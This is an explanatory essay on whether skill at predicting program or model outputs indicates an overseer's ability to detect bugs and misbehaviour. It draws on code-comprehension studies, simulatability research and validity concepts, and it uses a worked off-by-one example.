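# Output prediction as a test of whether overseers understand a model

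## Output prediction, tracing and bug finding as tests of understanding

In an output prediction test, someone predicts what a program will return for a given input. Researchers who study how programmers read code have long treated a correct prediction as a sign that the reader understands the program. Machine-learning researchers have used similar tests since the 2010s. A person or a second AI model studies a model and then predicts its output on new inputs, and a high score counts as evidence of understanding.

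An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether another system is behaving as it should. It has to notice misbehaviour, which here means any departure from what the system should do, whether a plain error or a hidden tendency. Overseers are hard to test on this directly, because nobody has a full list of a real system's misbehaviour to check their findings against. Output predictions are easier to check, because running the system shows whether they were right. If good predictors were also good at spotting misbehaviour, a quick prediction test would show which people and which monitoring models to trust as overseers.

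Whether they are is an empirical question, but a very small program is enough to show why the answer could be no.

### One function, three tasks

The Python function below should return how many of the scores are 50 or more. This statement of what the function should do is its specification.

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        if scores[i] >= 50:
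            count = count + 1
    return count
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so this loop, which starts at 1, skips the first score. Ammann and Offutt use nearly the same mistake as a teaching example in *Introduction to Software Testing*. Their function numZero should count the zeros in a list, but its loop also starts one place too late.

Three tasks can test whether a reader understands count_passes. In tracing, the reader follows the program step by step and states the values it holds along the way. In output prediction, the reader gives only the final value. In bug detection, the reader finds a place where the program does something other than what it should. Tracing requires the reader to write out the mechanism, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. Output prediction does not show whether the reader has the mechanism right.

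Here is the trace for two lists that hold much the same scores:

| Step | Input [40, 70, 90] | Input [70, 40, 90] |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | count is 0 | count is 0 |
| i = 1 | reads 70, count becomes 1 | reads 40, count stays 0 |
| i = 2 | reads 90, count becomes 2 | reads 90, count becomes 1 |
| Value returned | 2 | 1 |
| Value the specification requires | 2 | 2 |

For [40, 70, 90] the function returns 2, which is correct because the score it skipped was a fail. A correct prediction on this list doesn't show that the reader noticed the fault, or even that they read the loop properly. Someone who assumed that the loop covers the whole list, as most loops do, would also predict 2.

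Readers do fall back on that sort of assumption. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes an experiment by Ajami and colleagues that compared ordinary loops with loops that start or stop in unusual places. Participants made more mistakes about what the unusual loops do. Feitelson interprets the error rate as reflecting surprise, or how far the code departs from what the reader expects.

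For [70, 40, 90] the function returns 1 where the specification requires 2. The function returns one less than the correct count whenever the first score is 50 or more, and the correct count otherwise. If every list in a prediction quiz starts with a score below 50, the function returns the correct count on all of them, even if the quiz has a thousand questions.

Software testers distinguish a fault (a defect in the code) from an error (a wrong internal state that the fault produces) and a failure (wrong behaviour visible from outside the program), as Praphamontripong (2026) explains in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides from the University of Virginia. A tester sees a failure only if the run reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the program's state, the corruption carries through to the output, and the tester looks at the part of the output that is wrong. With numZero, the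 list [4, 6, 0] produces an error but no failure, while [0, 4, 6] produces both.

The run of count_passes on [40, 70, 90] likewise contains an error without a failure, because i starts at the wrong value but the count is still right. Tracing therefore gives a reader more chances to notice the fault than output prediction does, since the wrong starting value appears in the traces of both lists but affects the output of only one. To notice it, the reader still has to know that i should not start at 1.

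### Knowing what the code should do

Suppose three people get the list [70, 40, 90] and have to predict the output.

Ana reads the loop carefully, but nobody has told her what the function is for. Her copy uses single letters in place of the names, as experimenters often do so that readers can't guess the purpose from them. She predicts 1, gets full marks and has no reason to suspect a bug. Ben knows the specification and skims the code. He predicts 2 and loses the mark, but when he sees the function return 1 he knows there is a bug. Carla knows the specification and reads the loop. She predicts 1 and reports the bug before anyone runs the program.

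Ana ties with Carla on output prediction, with Ben last, but Ana comes last on bug detection. Ben found the bug through a failed prediction. He could avoid simulating the code himself only because a computer ran it for him on a list that happened to start with a pass.

To predict output, a person only has to simulate what the code does. To find the bug by reading, as Carla did, a person must also have an idea of what the code should do and compare the two. Skill at simulation does not provide either of these. Suppose the first score in every list belongs to a practice test that the teacher does not want to count. Then count_passes is correct, even though its code, traces and outputs are the same as before, because the bug was a mismatch between the code and a specification that has now changed.

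Research on programmers makes the same separation. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, defines code comprehension as a person's act of inferring the meaning of source code and the degree to which they succeed. Wyrich divides that meaning into what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. Output prediction covers only what the code does. Wyrich also describes Gilmore's model of debugging, in which the programmer has one mental picture of the program and another of the problem it should solve, and debugging centres on noticing where they disagree. Gilmore's evidence suggested that programmers catch bugs while they are still working out the code, rather than by checking a finished picture of the program. So simulation and comparison can overlap, although the programmer still needs a picture of the problem to compare the program with.

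Some bugs take more understanding to find than others. A reader can find a syntax error by scanning the text, with little idea of what the function is for, and Feitelson warns experimenters that such bugs are a poor test of comprehension. Errors of omission, where the code lacks something it needs, require the most understanding. No line is wrong, so the reader can notice what is missing only by already having some idea of what the code is meant to do. This matters for AI systems, whose misbehaviour may consist of failing to give a warning.

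Output prediction can also test different levels of understanding. Feitelson points out that a reader can work out what code prints by going through it one instruction at a time, "much like an interpreter would", without understanding its overall purpose. He classes this as interpretation, a level below comprehension. Feitelson counts the same question as a test of comprehension if the experimenter takes the code away before asking it, because the reader must then rely on some general idea of what the code does.

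### The same tasks for machine-learning models

The idea reached machine learning through the debate over interpretability, which is roughly whether people can understand how a model arrives at its answers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) set out a strict version that applies tracing to models instead of programs. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton added that no type of model passes automatically, since a linear model with too many inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to step through than a compact neural network.

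Nobody can step through a large language model by hand. Later researchers mostly kept the word "simulatable" but used it to mean that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs without stepping through it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave the two standard forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation of the model and must state the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output.

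Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the counterfactual task. They showed people a model's answer to one input, edited the input, and asked them to predict the model's answer to the edited version. They did this because collecting predictions is easier to do at scale than asking people to invent edits. Most recent work follows them. Forward simulation is output prediction applied to a machine-learning model, and counterfactual simulation means predicting how a model's answer would change if its input changed. In either case, the predictor may be a person or another model.

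Both forms of the counterfactual task work on count_passes, which returned 2 for [40, 70, 90]. In the first, the reader predicts what the function would return if the 40 were an 80. The answer is still 2, although the specification now requires 3. In the second, the reader looks for a change to the input that would make the function return 3. No change works while the list has three scores, because the function only counts two of them. A reader who works that out has learned that the first score never matters, so a well-chosen counterfactual question can bring a reader closer to the fault than a single forward prediction does. The reader still needs the specification to know that ignoring the first score is a mistake.

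Current studies usually run the task twice in order to measure what an explanation adds. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from 2026, is typical. Write x for the original input, y for the model's answer, x′ for the edited input and e for an explanation of the original answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor P guess the model's answer to x′ under two conditions:

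- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The simulatability gain is the improvement in accuracy when the explanation is present. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same two-phase comparison to language models' explanations of their own answers.

As Ben's case showed, if a model is right nine times out of ten, a person who knows nothing about it can predict its answers with 90 per cent accuracy by answering each question correctly. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing their test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. With two possible answers, a person who always gives the true one then scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing at random. The balanced test is a much better measure of whether people know the model, but they still don't have to say which of its outputs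 are mistakes.

Writing the specification is also usually the hard part for models. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability where they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. For example, no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or turn a general idea of fairness into a complete set of rules. If they are right, overseers are most needed where they have the least complete specification to compare the model with.

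Lipton retells a medical case that illustrates this. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A person who had learned this pattern could predict the effect of asthma on the model's output quite well. But they would also have to know why the asthmatic patients had died less often to recognize that the model would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs urgent care.

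Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished between the two skills. They listed forward and counterfactual simulation under simplified tasks, and gave identifying errors as an example of a real end-task. They considered it an open problem to determine which simplified tasks keep the essence of the real ones.

### How often researchers use each task

In research on programmers, output prediction is far more common than bug detection. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) mapped 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand source code, and recorded the tasks each study gave its participants. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended the counts to March 2026. A study can appear in more than one row.

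| Task | Studies, 1979–2019 | Studies to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | 37 |
| Predict the output | 26 | 30 |
| Summarise the code | 22 | 25 |
| Find a bug | 7 | 9 |
| Fix a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Give a trace | 1 | 1 |
| Judge whether the code is correct | 1 | 1 |

Only one study asked for a full trace, but researchers ask for parts of a trace fairly often. Arvan and colleagues also sorted the 111 questions that researchers ask under the broad heading of "comprehension questions". Of these, 34 require the reader to simulate the program, and 17 of those 34 are about its internal state, such as the final value of a variable, which is part of a trace.

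Bug finding is used less often than output prediction, and no such correction closes the gap. Researchers who do use it mostly treat it as another way to measure comprehension. Hofmeister and colleagues, for instance, measured how long professional developers took to find a defect when variable names were full words, abbreviations or single letters, and found that developers were fastest with full words. Wyrich and colleagues are wary of going further, to tasks such as fixing a bug or extending a program, because these also require a good deal of problem-solving, which makes the results hard to interpret as a measure of comprehension alone. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure comprehension, but an overseer has to do the extra problem-solving too.

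### From a score to an overseer

Researchers use these tasks because they cannot observe understanding directly. Arvan and colleagues call the substitute a comprehension proxy and describe it as a task, such as predicting an output, paired with a measure, such as the time taken or the share of correct answers. The quality of a proxy depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures.

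The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the issue comes up whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality with no operational definition. It therefore applies to a personality questionnaire or a test of whether someone understands a program, but not to a ruler.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Output prediction does well on face validity, which is whether the test looks sensible, because it seems hard to predict something you don't understand. It does worse on content validity, which is whether the test covers all the important parts of what it is testing, because it leaves out the specification. Predictive validity is whether the test predicts later performance,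 and the performance that matters for an overseer is finding misbehaviour.

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests that measure the same quality. Few studies have compared common measures of code comprehension, and Wyrich's 2023 review reports that those studies overwhelmingly found no correlation between them. In the 2026 comparison by Arvan and colleagues, however, questions about inputs and outputs tracked expert judgement better than most alternatives did. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 AI benchmarks, points out that agreement with an older test means little if nobody has validated the older test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4 per cent presented any evidence of construct validity.

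Choosing an overseer by their prediction score requires two inferences. The first is that someone who predicts the system well understands it. This inference fails if the person used a shortcut, such as giving the correct answer instead of predicting the model's output, or if the test items didn't test the part of the mechanism that matters. Better test design can greatly reduce both problems.

The other inference is that a person who understands the system will notice when it misbehaves. Better prediction items do not help here, because this inference can fail even when the score accurately measures how well the person knows the mechanism. The person may not know what the system should do, or may know but not compare that with what it is doing when it matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments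 with a model that priced apartments. They found that people predicted a simple model best when they could see its workings, but that seeing the workings made people less likely to correct its large mistakes.

The older research on programmers helps little with this step. Of the 95 studies that Wyrich and colleagues mapped, 67 were mainly about what makes code easier or harder to understand, and the other 28 were mainly about what correlates with understanding, often with the aim of measuring it better. None examined what understanding code leads to. A direct test would score the same people, or the same monitoring models, on both predicting a system's behavior and finding its faults, after telling them what the system should do.

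## Output prediction compared with expert judgement of code

Researchers cannot measure understanding directly, so they need something else to check a comprehension proxy against. Arvan and colleagues had five experienced professional engineers rank eight pieces of code by how hard they are to understand. Then 44 students worked on the same code. Of the 14 proxies tested, the time students took to predict the output gave the ranking closest to the engineers' ranking. This is the best recent evidence for output prediction as a measure of comprehension, but it concerns how hard code is to understand rather than how well a particular reader understands it.

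Arvan and colleagues decided against giving students and professionals the same tasks and comparing their scores. That design would have been more obvious, but it assumes that at least one of the tasks is valid. If both groups struggle with the same code, the task gives consistent results but could still be measuring the wrong thing.

### How the engineers ranked the code

The eight pieces of code were Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from widely used open-source projects. Each had 18 to 22 lines and used only standard Java types, so readers didn't need to know the project it came from. The method isValidProjectName needs no special knowledge, while atan2, which calculates an angle, is easier for a reader who remembers some trigonometry. The researchers removed the comments explaining each method's purpose but kept the original names, so a reader of isValidProjectName still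 had a fair idea of its specification.

The engineers followed the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Researchers in medicine and forecasting use it to get a group judgement from experts when nobody has the right answer to check against. The experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the other answers and reasons, and then answer again. The anonymity reduces the influence of senior or forceful members.

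This panel went through three rounds:

1. Each engineer described what every method does, explained how hard it was to understand, ranked all eight and justified the ranking. They could rank methods as equal.
2. The researchers listed the points on which the rankings conflicted, with the reasons on each side. The engineers read these and ranked the methods again.
3. The engineers discussed the remaining conflicts in an anonymous online forum, where the moderator avoided commenting on their judgements. They then settled on a final ranking.

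The eight methods make 28 pairs. All five engineers agreed on the order of 13 pairs in the first round and 21 by the third. Arvan and colleagues calculated Kendall's W, which is 0 when a group's rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It rose from 0.74 to 0.85, then 0.93. In the final rankings, all five engineers put methods 1 and 2 at the easy end and four put method 6 last, but they still disagreed about the middle. The researchers averaged the five rankings to get a single order.

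Members of a Delphi panel usually converge because they read each other's reasons, so the first-round figure of 0.74 is the only one for independent judgement. It is fairly high, which suggests that the engineers were responding to something in the code and not just to each other.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To compare the students' results with this order, Arvan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). It counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The final rankings of two of the engineers show how it works:

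| | Easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Expert C | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 7, 8, 6 |
| Expert E | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 3, 6, 8 |

The two rankings order methods 3 and 7 differently, and also methods 6 and 8, but they order the other 26 pairs the same way. So τ = (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The study uses τ_b, which also adjusts for ties and gives the same result when there are none. With eight methods, each extra pair ordered differently lowers τ by about 0.07.

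### What the students' results showed

The students were computer science undergraduates at two American universities, with an average of about three years of Java experience. After reading each method, they did four short tasks in random order. They described what the method does, worked out what it returns for one given input, answered a question about its syntax (such as where a variable appears), and rated how hard the code and the task were. The researchers recorded answers and times, averaged each measure over the students, and used the averages to rank the methods from easiest to hardest.

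| Proxy | τ with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct predictions only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the code was to understand | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the tasks | 0.50 |
| Time spent rating the task's difficulty | 0.18 |
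| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness of the syntax answer | −0.37 |

Arvan and colleagues report that output prediction times matched the engineers' combined ranking as closely as Experts C and E matched each other (0.86). The correctness of the predictions also followed the engineers' ranking well, but less closely.

The syntax results support the use of output prediction because they show that some questions about code don't test understanding. Students were, if anything, slightly more accurate about the syntax of the methods that the engineers found harder. Arvan and colleagues think some earlier findings should be re-examined for this reason. For instance, Asenov and colleagues tested whether richer visual displays help people understand code, and they measured understanding by how quickly and accurately developers answered yes/no questions about the code's structure.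 The displays may have made the structure easier to spot without improving understanding.

The students could see the code while they answered, so by Feitelson's standard the output task tested interpretation rather than comprehension. The time they took to give the output still matched the engineers' ranking better than the time they took to describe the code's purpose, though only by two pairs out of 28. Interpretation may be a lower level of understanding, but the time it takes seems to be a good guide to how hard engineers find the code.

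### Why time did better than correctness

If nearly everyone gets two methods right, correctness can't show which is harder, but time can. A student who works out the output in 20 seconds gets the same mark as one who needs three minutes, if both are right. Arvan and colleagues similarly argue that studies that only score people's explanations of code can show whether readers interpret the code correctly, but may underestimate how much harder some code is than other code. Scoring explanations also adds noise because graders can disagree. The researchers' graders reached only moderate agreement on the students' descriptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

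Correctness also seems to depend more on the reader than time does. Students who rated themselves as better programmers than their classmates, or as more experienced in object-oriented programming, made more correct predictions. Students one standard deviation above average in object-oriented experience had about 1.6 times the odds of a correct prediction that average students had. Neither rating was significantly related to time. The evidence is thin, since the researchers tested about 50 links between students' backgrounds and their results, and two or three would probably reach significance by chance. However, five did, all for the correctness of predictions or descriptions.

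If that pattern is real, time was the better measure partly because the study was ranking code. Differences between readers make it harder to compare methods, but someone choosing an overseer wants to measure those differences.

The best proxy in the study, time measured over all predictions, also includes wrong predictions. It scored 0.86, while time over correct predictions alone scored 0.79, a difference of one pair. Including wrong predictions hardly matters for ranking methods, because a student who struggles with a method and then gets it wrong has still shown that it is hard, but a slow, wrong prediction from an overseer provides much less useful information.

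Response time would also be a poor measure of how well people understand misleading code. The function count_passes skips the first score, so a reader who assumes that the loop covers the whole list will answer quickly but get the wrong output for [70, 40, 90]. The function would look easy if judged by time, but a low share of correct answers would show that people misread it.

### How much eight methods can establish

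With eight methods, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The sample can therefore separate good proxies from bad ones but is too small to rank the good ones reliably. Output time beat description time by two pairs. The highest of 14 correlations is also likely to be somewhat inflated by chance, and a different set of methods could put another proxy first.

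Arvan and colleagues found that the general pattern held when they combined the engineers' rankings differently, when they used one engineer's rankings at a time, and when they compared the two universities (although only seven students came from the second). A particular engineer or group of students is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But every check used the same eight methods, with the same single output question for each. The researchers had ChatGPT draft candidate questions, reviewed them, and picked one at random for each method. As the count_passes example showed, one input may exercise only part of a function, so a different input could have made a method look easier or harder.

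*Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) lists synthetic code, student participants, single languages, short methods and small samples among the design choices that threaten the validity of most earlier experiments. Arvan and colleagues used real code, but their study has the other four limitations. They also excluded methods that depend on a project's own types, although professional programmers spend much of their time on such code. The case for output prediction is therefore strongest for short, self-contained functions.

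### Code that looks easy

The engineers ranked the methods by how hard each one seemed to understand. Nobody checked the rankings against success at a later task, such as changing or repairing the code. Expert judgement is a sensible standard for many purposes, since experienced engineers have seen a lot of code and watched colleagues struggle with it. It works less well for code that is harder than it looks.

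Feitelson's *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* discusses code of this kind and describes a measure of deceptiveness that Scalabrino and colleagues based on the gap between how well people think they understand code and how well they actually do. A panel of engineers would probably rank count_passes among the easiest functions, because it is short and has clear names and one familiar-looking loop. If they all missed the loop's late start, they would agree perfectly, and a proxy that matched their ranking would get a high score.

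Other researchers use success at a task as the standard. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* measured how long programmers took to correctly repair faulty methods from two real applications. Someone who finds the code easy but never notices the fault does badly on that measure. The repair task is much closer to what an overseer does, but it also takes much more effort to run. In the replication, seven students had 28 methods to correct.

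### Ranking code and ranking readers

A proxy can be excellent for comparing pieces of code but poor for comparing the people who read them. Suppose two students predict the outputs of three methods that the engineers rank as easy, medium and hard. Dana takes 30, 60 and 120 seconds and gets every prediction wrong. Eli takes 45, 90 and 180 seconds and gets every one right. Both sets of times match the engineers' ranking perfectly (τ = 1). A company that used prediction time to choose a reviewer would choose Dana, who was faster but got every prediction wrong.

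Averaging students' results also helps to rank code, but not people. When Arvan and colleagues used each student's results separately, the correlations were lower and varied more, because of individual differences and noise. Students also got faster with practice, answering the output question about seven seconds sooner with each further method, with no significant change in accuracy. The random order of the methods spreads this effect across the averages, but it would not correct for differences in practice in a hiring test where some candidates have practised the format and others haven't.

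*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* describes a study designed to compare readers. The researchers recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 programmers during comprehension tasks, and scored them on speed and correctness together, which would put Eli well ahead of Dana. The better performers read in a more targeted way, skipped more of the code and had a lower mental workload. Skipping code is efficient for learning what a program does, but it might be a drawback when looking for a fault in a line that seems routine. A comprehension score alone can't show whether skipping makes readers miss such faults.

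The result from Arvan and colleagues is still useful for oversight. A company could use prediction times to find the parts of a system that its reviewers are likely to struggle with, and give those parts more time or more reviewers. It would need other evidence to choose the reviewers.

### The missing debugging tasks

Students don't look for bugs in any of the 14 proxies. Arvan and colleagues left out debugging and maintenance because these tasks are rarer in the literature and cost more to run. Their results therefore can't show whether the methods whose output students took longer to predict are also the ones whose faults people miss, or whether the students who predicted well would have found more faults.

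Adding a debugging task would have raised another problem, because researchers do not agree on what bug finding measures. Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues note that it is unclear which aspects of understanding are captured by the various comprehension tasks, including output prediction and bug detection. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment that used bug finding as its measure of comprehension. Programmers searched for mutations (small deliberate faults) in code they had written or in code from a language model. The researchers later doubted whether they had measured comprehension at all, because participants remembered more of the code they had written and the test may have measured that memory. However, how well participants said they understood the code had a significant effect on how long they took per mutation, which suggests that comprehension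 and bug finding are connected.

Finding faults by remembering what the code used to look like is a flaw in a comprehension experiment, but it still serves an overseer, for whom finding the faults matters more than measuring comprehension. To learn whether output prediction identifies people who can find faults, researchers have to give the same readers both tasks.

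## Whether programmers who can trace code can also find its bugs

Researchers have rarely compared the same programmers' scores on output prediction and bug detection. They have more often compared related skills, such as tracing code and writing it, or writing code and debugging it. The results suggest that finding bugs requires more than the ability to trace code, but the evidence is indirect and some of it is weaker than it first appears.

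### Early comparisons between tasks

Dunsmore and Roper published an early comparison of ways to measure code comprehension in 2000. More than twenty years later, Feitelson knew of no other empirical evaluation of these measures. Dunsmore and Roper concluded that tasks in which people mentally simulate the code gave the best results, and that asking people how well they understood the code was also a good indicator. Feitelson calls these results preliminary. He also cites work by Dunsmore and colleagues in which people who felt they understood the code better were better at finding bugs. This fits the mutation experiment described earlier.

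It is tempting to join these findings together. If simulation goes with self-rated understanding, and self-rated understanding goes with finding bugs, then people who simulate code well should also find its bugs. But correlations do not combine so neatly. Write r₁ for the correlation between simulation and self-rated understanding, and r₂ for the correlation between self-rated understanding and bug finding. The correlation between simulation and bug finding can then lie anywhere in the range

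r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6, the correlation between simulating code and finding bugs can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so people who simulate code well could even be slightly worse than average at finding bugs. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, they must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that this correlation is positive.

### Tracing, explaining and writing code

Research on novice programmers has a similar gap. In 2001 a working group found that many students could not write a simple program after their introductory course, and suspected that weak problem-solving was the cause. Lister and colleagues tested another explanation in *A multi-national study of reading and tracing skills in novice programmers* (2004). They gave students multiple-choice questions about existing code. In one type, students worked out the value of a variable after the code had run. In the other, they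 were told what the code should do and chose the missing lines.

About a quarter of the students scored no better than guessing, so many of them had trouble reading code as well as writing it. Students also did worse at choosing missing lines of code than at working out the values of variables. This matters for bug detection because choosing a missing line, unlike working out a value, requires comparing the code with a specification.

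Later studies asked students to explain a piece of code in plain English. Some students correctly described each line, while others summarised what the whole piece was for, as academics almost always did. Philpott, Robbins and Whalley found in 2007 that students who got less than half of their tracing right usually couldn't give such a summary.

*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) compared these skills in a single exam that students took after one semester of Java. Of the 78 students, 38 let the researchers use their exam papers.

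| Task | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Trace code without loops | 77% |
| Find syntax errors | 66% |
| Trace code with loops | 48% |
| Explain in plain English what code does | 40% |
| Write code | 37% |
| Explain why a program sometimes fails | 25% |

Marks for tracing loops accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in marks for writing code, and marks for explaining code accounted for 7 per cent, but together they accounted for 46 per cent. Lopez and colleagues suggested that programming skills may form a hierarchy, with knowledge of the language at the bottom, tracing loops and explaining code in the middle, and writing code at the top. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, thought the sample was too small to strongly support this hierarchy.

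The question about a failing program was the closest the exam came to debugging. Students read half a page of code that compiled and ran but sometimes stopped with an error for accessing a position outside its data structure, and they had to explain why. They already knew that the code had a fault and what kind of failure it caused, which is much more than an overseer usually knows. Even so, at least half scored no more than half a mark out of six.

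Some of the students may have done badly because they knew little about exceptions, the errors that stop a Java program in this way. The averages also can't show whether the students who traced loops well were the ones who could explain the fault. Lopez and colleagues' analysis doesn't show this either, because it used the marks to explain how well students write code.

### Good programmers and good debuggers

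Other studies of novices have looked at debugging directly. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2005) and Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008) for the finding that good debuggers are usually good programmers, but the reverse is not always true.

This is what we would expect if debugging took programming skill plus something else. But the same pattern can appear simply because fewer people count as good debuggers. Suppose that 100 students take a programming test and a debugging test, with these invented results:

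| | Good debugger | Not a good debugger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programmer | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Not a good programmer | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Eighty per cent of the good debuggers are good programmers, but only 40 per cent of the good programmers are good debuggers. The percentages differ only because twice as many students count as "good" on the programming test as on the debugging test. If the top 25 students on each test were labelled "good", the two percentages would be equal, however the skills were related.

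The two skills are still related in this example, since a good programmer is four times as likely as a weaker one to be a good debugger. A company that hired only good programmers as reviewers would get more good debuggers than one that hired at random, but 60 per cent of its reviewers would not be good debuggers.

In *Debugging* (2008), Fitzgerald and colleagues also separated finding bugs from fixing them. Students found 70 per cent of the bugs and fixed 97 per cent of those they found. Their main difficulty seems to have been noticing the bugs, although the ones they missed may also have been harder to fix. They had the most trouble with arithmetic errors and incorrect loop conditions, which, like the late start in count_passes, are faults in lines that look normal.

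Part of the difference between debuggers may come from how they work. *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging* observed three students who thought aloud as they debugged. Understanding the code helped them, but so did gathering evidence and following a good workflow. Imprecision and a lack of sustained effort held them back. Three students are too few to show how much each habit matters. Still, a short prediction quiz would probably show little about whether someone keeps looking after an hour without finding anything.

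### When measures of comprehension disagree

Different measures of comprehension can give different results about who understands the code, even on the same task. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, searched for studies that had tested whether the common measures correlate. They examined 285 papers and kept seven.

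Two of the researchers rated the strength of each study's evidence from 1 to 5, on a scale Wohlin had adapted from criminal law. Five of the seven studies supported the view that the measures do not correlate, and three of these counted as strong evidence. The other two found a correlation, but neither counted as strong evidence.

Most of these studies compare time, accuracy and physiological measures (such as brain activity) with one another, rather than output prediction with bug detection. Three of them found no correlation between time and accuracy, while two found that they were related. The results may differ because some fast readers are skilled and others are wrong. Muñoz Barón and colleagues could not identify why the measures agreed in some studies but not in others.

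The profile therefore shows that the choice of measure can affect a study's conclusions, not that good predictors are poor at finding bugs. Of the 95 comprehension experiments the researchers started from, 37 had used only one measure. If a study compared how quickly people predict outputs with how many bugs they find, a weak correlation might reflect the difference between speed and accuracy rather than a difference between the two skills.

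### Three kinds of thinking

Wyrich traces some of this confusion to the lack of a shared definition, which has left researchers treating comprehension as whatever their tasks measure. To be more specific, Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) divide comprehension into three facets in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*. Analytical thinking means working out what individual parts of the code do and building up from there. Abstract thinking means interpreting those parts using an overall understanding of the program. Critical thinking means judging whether the code is correct, efficient and easy to understand.

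Bartl and colleagues classify output prediction as a test of analytical and abstract thinking, and say error detection requires critical thinking as well. If they are right, people who are good at detecting errors should usually be good at predicting outputs, but many good predictors could still be poor at detecting errors. This would be a genuine case of the pattern reported for debuggers and programmers. However, the classification comes from an analysis of what each task seems to require, and Bartl and colleagues did not try to show that the three kinds of thinking are separate psychological abilities.

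Their own trial shows how hard it is to be sure what a task requires. They wrote twelve tasks about short pieces of code and gave them to 34 participants. Many of the tasks meant to test several facets prompted mainly analytical thinking. One used a loop with uninformative variable names, which participants could trace step by step but were also supposed to recognise as a pattern. Instead they concentrated on individual elements, and often confused an item's position in a list with the item itself. A free-text question that asked participants to evaluate some code did get them to think critically. Ten of the twelve tasks needed revision. A second trial with eight people went clearly better.

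If a bug detection task needs only analytical thinking, its scores may correlate well with output prediction scores because both tasks measure the same thing. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that good predictors are also good critics of code.

Other work supports Gilmore's suggestion that programmers catch bugs while still trying to understand the code. Bartl and colleagues cite Basili and Mills, who observed programmers judging whether code was correct as they read it, and Votipka and colleagues, who saw the same in people analysing software for security flaws. Some readers may judge correctness out of habit, even when an output prediction question gives them no reason to.

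### Shortcuts in both tasks

Feitelson warns that participants may be lazy and understand only as much as the task requires. This affects both tracing code and finding bugs, so two people with very different levels of understanding can get the same score.

Feitelson gives the example of a null-pointer error, where code tries to use an object that does not exist. A reader can sometimes spot one without knowing what the function is for, by scanning for a variable that the code uses before storing anything in it. Feitelson prefers to test comprehension with errors of meaning, such as a call to the wrong function, rather than with null-pointer or syntax errors.

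Some bugs have obvious signs. Feitelson describes an experiment by Schankin and colleagues with code that should turn names like user_name into userName. The code contained one function that capitalises the first letter of a word and another that makes it lower case. The bug was a call to the second function where the first was needed, which left the capitalising function unused. A reader could become suspicious just by noticing that. A high score on bugs with such obvious signs doesn't show that someone can find bugs that lack them.

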